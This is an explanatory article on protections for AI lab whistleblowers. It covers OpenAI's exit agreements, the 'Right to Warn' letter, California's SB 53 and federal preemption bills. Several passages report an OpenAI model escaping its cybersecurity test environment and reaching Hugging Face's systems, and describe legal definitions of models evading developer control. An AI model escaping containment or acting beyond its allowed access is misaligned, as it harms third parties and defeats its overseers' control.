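# Why AI lab whistleblowers and safety advocates want state whistleblower protections kept from federal preemption

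## What stopped AI lab employees from warning the public?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting certain wrongs or dangers to certain recipients, such as a regulator. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, said that secrecy agreements and gaps in these laws kept them from warning the public about AI's risks. California has since passed a statute that covers some of these warnings. Proposals in Congress could override it, and whistleblower groups and AI safety advocates want Congress to leave the state's protections in place.

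American employment is at will by default, which means an employer may fire a worker at any time and for almost any reason unless a contract or a specific law forbids it. Firing an engineer for complaining about safety is therefore usually legal unless a whistleblower law covers the complaint. Lawyers call such punishment retaliation, which also includes demotions and lawsuits. Retaliation is hard to prove even where it is illegal, because the employer will usually offer another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

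No single federal statute protects all whistleblowers. Congress has tended to legislate after a scandal, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these statutes generally protect private-sector workers only if they report one of the specific forms of wrongdoing the statutes cover. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but it protects only government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, likewise applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of law, according to the California Senate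 Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

There is a sensible reason to protect only employees who report broken rules. A court can judge an employee's belief against a specific rule, and the rule gives the employer some notice of which complaints it must tolerate, whereas experts can disagree for years about whether something is dangerous. The limit does little harm in an industry like aviation, where a serious hazard will often breach an existing regulation, but it does much more where the hazards are new and few rules exist.

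Under federal preemption, a valid federal law can make state laws unenforceable, either because they conflict with it or because Congress has expressly barred states from regulating the subject. The state law now at stake is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

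### OpenAI's exit agreements

Technology start-ups pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over a period of service. At OpenAI this stake often made up most of an employee's expected earnings. On 17 May 2024, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars (Piper, 2024, quoted in Willison, 2024).

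Few outsiders knew of the agreement until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it, because nobody who signed could mention it. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. According to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and said he had been ready to lose it all. Later accounts sometimes round the sum up to nearly $2 million or describe the money as lost. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, so it is safer to say that he put the money at risk.

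OpenAI retreated within a week of the Vox article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X the day after it was published and called the affair one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Altman also wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity threat, signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures do not prove that he read every clause, but they make his claim harder to believe.

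On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. The message came with an apology from the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement to CNBC, which Quartz quoted, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

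This let most former staff criticize OpenAI, but not explain their criticism if that meant revealing confidential information. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, published by AIWI, a group that helps AI insiders who are considering raising concerns, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that he had signed something on joining and was "still not completely free to speak". AIWI adds that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. Both companies changed course voluntarily, under public pressure, and no change in the law prevented them or other labs from writing similar terms later.

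### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some OpenAI insiders argued that the agreements had been illegal from the start. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the laws on investment and company disclosure. Their lawyers then wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and made it public on 13 July.

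The legal theory rests on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), made under the Dodd-Frank Act, which bars companies from impeding people who want to tell the SEC about possible securities violations. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), which draws on material from the complainants' lawyers, notes that the rules reach privately held companies as well as listed ones, an important point since OpenAI had no listed shares. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm itself, lists four alleged violations:

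- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the very agreements that contained the violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure term, make the company tell past and present employees that they had a right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. They did not accept that OpenAI's May reforms settled the matter, and precedent supported them. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality form even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

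OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong answered that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the complainants, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to them, while an SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency does not comment on whether a submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). AIWI found no public record of any SEC action. The word "illegal" in the law firm's headline is therefore the complainants' claim, which no regulator has publicly endorsed.

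The complaint had more visible effects in Congress. Grassley told the Associated Press (2024) that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. In a letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language and how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to speak to federal authorities. Five other senators had written in July to ask OpenAI to confirm, among other things, that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, according to the text from Senator Schatz's office. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

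Even a complete victory at the SEC would have had a narrow effect, because Rule 21F-17(a) protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. At the time, Kohn advised AI employees that the safest way to report safety concerns or regulatory violations was to file anonymously with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets. An engineer who feared that a model could help someone build a weapon would have had to report that fear to a financial regulator, and would have been best protected if the facts also amounted to misleading investors.

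### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people had raised this wider problem a few weeks earlier, on 4 June 2024, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to the companies building advanced AI. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said those four stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent researchers, endorsed the letter.

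The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Hilton and colleagues wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signers "are not yet regulated".

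They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
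3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise concerns with those same bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers asked for the freedom to take confidential information straight to the public only while no adequate anonymous process for raising concerns existed. They agreed that employees should try such a process first once it exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, told Business Insider that the four principles grew out of the nondisclosure agreements and OpenAI's firing of another employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner.

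OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Google DeepMind did not immediately respond. The hotline partly met the second principle, but OpenAI later said that hotline reports go to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and that some matters then go to a board committee. The signers had wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent body.

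OpenAI has since published its internal policy on raising concerns. The current version covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers or society, even if no one has broken a law. In announcing the revision, OpenAI (2026) also affirmed that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. Employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects, so the fourth principle remains largely unmet. AIWI also cautions that employees cannot enforce an internal policy unless it explicitly creates enforceable rights and their employment contract does not disclaim them.

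The insiders did not persuade everyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the Times article, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4 without proper safety review. Microsoft denied it at the time. The article suggested that the insiders might have given so few specifics because their agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the insiders had little to report or were keeping to their contracts.

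### What Saunders and Toner told the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI insiders' perspectives. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024), who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the company had for long periods had security vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He added that the team charged with finding ways to control much more capable systems no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

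Saunders attached the "Right to Warn" letter, which had addressed companies, to his testimony to legislators. If Congress wanted insiders to talk about problems, he wrote, it had to make this "safe and easy", with "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees". He also asked for third-party testing before and after deployment, and for an independent oversight body.

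Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board fired Altman and reinstated him days later. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told the senators that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She wrote that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do, when a clear safety standard should determine the launch date. Among several measures, she proposed transparency requirements, independent audits, and stronger whistleblower protections, so that employees would have clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.

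That last request addresses the gap described in the letter. Neither witness claimed in written testimony that the weak security or hurried testing broke a law, so an employee who reported the same problems in 2024 could not have counted on a statute that protects only reports of violations.

Saunders and Toner testified a year before SB 53 became law. Their testimony supports the need for whistleblower protection but doesn't address whether Congress should preempt that statute. Saunders and Kokotajlo had already written in August 2024 that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Their statement is evidence of sympathy for state action, but it isn't a view on preemption either.

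### Contracts that forbid speech and laws that do not cover it

In 2024, the insiders faced two obstacles. Their contracts barred them from criticising the company or revealing what they knew, and they risked losing their savings if they did. The law also offered little protection to someone warning of a danger that was not illegal.

Even if a lab cancelled every non-disparagement agreement it has ever signed, its current employees would still be employed at will, and the lab might still be free to fire one who warned a government agency about a lawful but reckless test. Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They write that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government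 body beforehand.

Closing the gap can likewise leave the contracts in force. A statute might bar a lab from firing anyone who reports a serious danger to a regulator, but not protect a former employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement to tell a journalist about the same danger. How much a whistleblower law helps people like Kokotajlo and Saunders therefore depends on which dangers it covers, whom it lets them tell, and whether it overrides the agreements they signed.

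## What does California's SB 53 protect, and what does it leave out?

California already had a broad whistleblower law before its legislature took up AI. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of law, and it forbids company rules that would prevent such reports. It does not protect employees who report dangerous but legal conduct, a gap that the "Right to Warn" letter criticized.

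SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. It makes some careless conduct illegal, so section 1102.5 covers reports of it. It also adds Labor Code section 1107.1, which lets certain employees report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

### Duties whose breach any employee may report

Most of SB 53 is about transparency. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has over $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates. The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which analysed the bill in September 2025, described the main duties:

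- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must then follow it.
- It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
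- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that employees in any job may report such a breach under section 1102.5. In 2024, an employee who saw a lab skip its own published safety tests could usually report only a broken promise, but now the lab may be breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputes. An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe the same thing could go to the state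 attorney general without showing that the model endangered anyone.

It is not entirely clear which companies have these duties. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. That count, based on public information about training runs, is now out of date. Anthropic had told the legislature that SB 53 would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, so their status depends only on the size of their training runs, and it would be surprising if their latest models fell below the computing threshold.

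Gaps in SB 53's duties also limit what employees can report. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack described earlier. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed Governor Newsom for preferring it to a broader bill. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

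If OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, an employee who told the state about the company's silence would not have been reporting a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 would still cover the report if the employee reasonably believed that the intrusion broke another law, such as one against computer crime. An employee who noticed before the hack that the test environment was weak would have found it much harder to claim protection.

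### Catastrophic risks and the employees who may report them

Section 1107.1 could help that last employee, but only if they held a qualifying job and the danger was large enough. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death, injury or loss of property.

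Nobody knows exactly how many employees this covers. LawAI says a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. It thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. The section does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to evaluate models or attack them to find flaws. A contractor who works full-time for one lab might argue in court that they are really an employee.

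A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. That risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
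- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very large dangers. According to LawAI, the definition doesn't cover a cyberattack directed by a human, however much damage it does, and might not cover a model that threatened hundreds of people through separate incidents. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still killed people.

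The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, the same standard as in section 1102.5. A catastrophic risk is by definition a harm that may still be avoided, so an employee can warn of one before any harm occurs, and an employee with reasonable cause can turn out to be wrong. Some critics have described the law as more demanding. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper itself reported that the law mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred. Most types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report. It does not limit what a covered employee may warn about.

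Rosenberg has a stronger point about the size of the threshold. An engineer who finds a flaw can rarely say whether it might kill 30 people or 60, and could lose their job if a judge later finds the higher estimate unreasonable. LawAI worries that this will deter people from reporting, and notes that New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

The two sections also differ in the people to whom an employee may report:

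| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A danger from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The attorney general or a federal authority |
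| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or an employee who can investigate, discover or correct the violation | A person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem |

Neither section lists the press, the public or private organisations as recipients of protected disclosures. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, so the law does not meet the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", so an employee could not be sure of protection for privately telling a senator about a danger that breaks no law, the kind Saunders described in public testimony after leaving OpenAI.

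The attorney general may not be able to do much with a whistleblower's warning either. According to LawAI, the office has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer has broken no law. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, the first due by January 2027.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a rule or agreement, like the contracts that kept people quiet in 2024, to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. A confidentiality clause therefore cannot block a warning to the attorney general, but it can still block one to a journalist. The San Francisco Public Press also reports that SB 53 does not address taking back equity, which OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened. A court might treat such a loss as retaliation if it followed a protected report, but the employee would have to argue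 this.

### The internal channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. The second principle of "Right to Warn" is similar, but it would also extend the anonymous process to regulators and an independent organisation.

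LawAI found two weaknesses in SB 53's anonymous reporting channel. Few people may be eligible to use it, so a company could often guess who wrote a report, and the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to find out. Employees also need only act in "good faith" to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

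Retaliation is hard to prove, so SB 53 substantially helps employees who do have a claim by shifting the burden of proof. The employee first has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described this shift in its analysis of the March 2025 draft, and LawAI lists it in the final law.

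The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing one would discourage other employees from coming forward. If the judge grants the injunction, it stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation. For a large frontier developer, that is less than 0.002% of annual revenue. The threat of a private lawsuit is probably the main deterrent, but it is uncertain how much an employer would have to pay. LawAI writes that a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages, while Luskin says the text does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects employers to dispute them. She also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which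 can send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Employees may also have claims outside SB 53. Luskin points out that California courts already let people sue over firings that violate public policy, without any threshold of 50 deaths. A law firm's blog post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, describes a pending case that could show how far California's existing protections extend to internal complaints about AI safety.

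### How the whistleblower section became narrower

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required independent audits and safety measures before training, and extended whistleblower protections to contractors and advisers. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate frontier models. In June 2025, the experts noted that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports.

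Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: the youth-led organisation Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They explained the whistleblower section in a joint statement, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted. The groups wrote that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger, but that broad confidentiality agreements could keep them from telling the government. The groups wanted an anonymous internal process so that companies could fix problems without government involvement, and a protected route to the authorities if that failed. Encode later accused OpenAI of intimidation tactics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

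The March 2025 draft protected employees in any role, though its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries was higher than the final law's 50. Later drafts added contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September removed these groups and limited the new protection to employees with safety responsibilities. The Assembly's privacy committee listed the removal of contractors among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, and noted that it would leave outside auditors and testers unprotected.

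The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, telling the committee that protection should stay tied to illegal acts because a "substantial danger" was too subjective a test. Their worry about vague standards is reasonable, but it concerns the kind of danger an employee may report and is not a reason to exclude contractors.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode gave the San Francisco Public Press a different defence. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". The law already addresses much of this concern by limiting who can receive a protected report. A contractor with the same protection as a covered employee could take a warning to the attorney general or a manager, but would gain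 no right to give it to a newspaper. Protecting more people would still mean more investigations for companies to answer, some over mistaken reports.

Some early supporters were unhappy with the compromise. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning" and said the broadest definition of a whistleblower is always the most protective. Rosenberg said if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

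Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. He defended the law as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports of practices that may be legal. The newspaper replied that federal laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles have protected such reports for years and also cover contractors. SB 53 goes further than California's general whistleblower law but not as far as the rules in some other dangerous industries.

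### Would SB 53 have protected the researchers OpenAI fired?

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a letter posted on 8 October, they said they feared their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

Each reported a different reason for being fired. Korbak had been the technical contact when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated the Hugging Face hack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied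 sharing its intellectual property and called the firings "pretextual". Wang wrote that the company said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously had access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment. It is unclear from these accounts exactly what information was at issue, so we can't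 tell from them who is right.

Suppose one of the three OpenAI researchers had told METR, a private organisation, about a real catastrophic risk. All three worked on safety teams, so they were probably covered employees. But on a plain reading, section 1107.1 of SB 53 would not protect the report, because METR is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority, and its staff are not OpenAI managers or covered employees. No known court decision has addressed the point.

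Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, similarly wrote that whistleblower law in general protects California employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures, and took no view on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. He wrote this before the researchers published their accounts.

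Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but that probably does not help him under this section. OpenAI's permission might show that he broke no policy, but the statute still does not list METR as a recipient. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Their public statements, as NPR and ABC News reported them, do not describe such a warning.

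Employees who remain at OpenAI can report concerns to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Nolan reported that Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to the company around the time of the firings, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Section 1107.1 would protect a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk to his office. However, METR's staff might be better able to judge the technical evidence, and LawAI warns that the attorney general's office will need specialist help to evaluate such reports.

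## How would federal preemption weaken whistleblower protection?

Congress could weaken California's whistleblower protections without mentioning them, because the right to report violations of a state AI law does little if that law is preempted. The effect would depend on the wording. A ban on nearly all state AI laws would remove most of what SB 53 added. The narrower bills of 2026 would leave the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, in place and create federal duties whose violation employees could report. It is unclear whether those bills would preempt section 1107.1, which protects employees who warn of dangers that break no law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these measures.

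### Attempts to override state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a tax and spending bill. It would have blocked all state AI laws that were not generally applicable and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) puts it in *Congress Should Do Something*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. House Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed in December.

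President Trump turned to executive power instead. An order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, because the task force still has to persuade a court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued throughout that neither the president nor the commission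 has the power to preempt state law.

Preemption returned to Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment without introducing it. The draft would create federal transparency and auditing duties for frontier developers and, for three years, override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

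In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Its preemption clause, unlike the June draft's, has no expiry date.

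On 16 October 2026 Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws. According to the report, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill's effect on SB 53 therefore depends on the new text.

Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. On 19 November she published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast expects the House to continue the debate over a rewritten bill. SB 53 remains in force in the meantime.

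### The December 2025 coalition letter

On 2 December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organisations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Three of the individuals, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Todor Markov, had worked at OpenAI. Of these three, only Hilton and Kokotajlo had signed "Right to Warn" by name. Stuart Russell, who had endorsed "Right to Warn", also signed the letter to Congress, but Saunders and Toner did not.

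Kokotajlo's support for state action was already on record, but this letter commits him to a position on preemption itself. The text, which Transparency International U.S. published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sets out three losses for whistleblowers:

1. States have made rules on automated decisions about jobs and housing, on biometric surveillance and on harm to children. Preemption would remove these rules, which "define what risks employees can report".
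2. Many states protect employees who report violations of law, and in 47 states the common law protects employees from dismissal for reporting violations of state public policy. Without the AI rules, employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".
3. Preemption would also end SB 53's protection for warnings about lawful catastrophic risks.

The signers argued for such laws by citing the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs, and the signers wrote that no employee would have had legal protection to report such concerns outside the company. This example supports their point about ordinary state rules better than their point about SB 53, because a danger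 to one user at a time falls far outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee would need to invoke some other law, such as a state rule on chatbots and minors.

The signers opposed "any federal measure" that would preempt state AI laws, but their reasoning best fits an outright ban on such laws. They called preemption without federal standards "simply deregulation by another name", which fairly describes the 2025 moratorium. They overstated the effect when they wrote that preemption would eliminate "any safety standards for AI". Even the moratorium would have left general laws on fraud or computer crime in place, and employees could still have reported breaches of those. Six months later, Obernolte and Trahan offered preemption together with federal duties, which changes the argument more than the survival of general laws does.

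### What AI safety groups object to

Most other critics of the 2026 bills have opposed preemption for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the Great American AI Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said states "should continue to lead on AI protections". Both comments appear in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

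The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new federal regime. That objection would apply even if the bill preempted no state laws.

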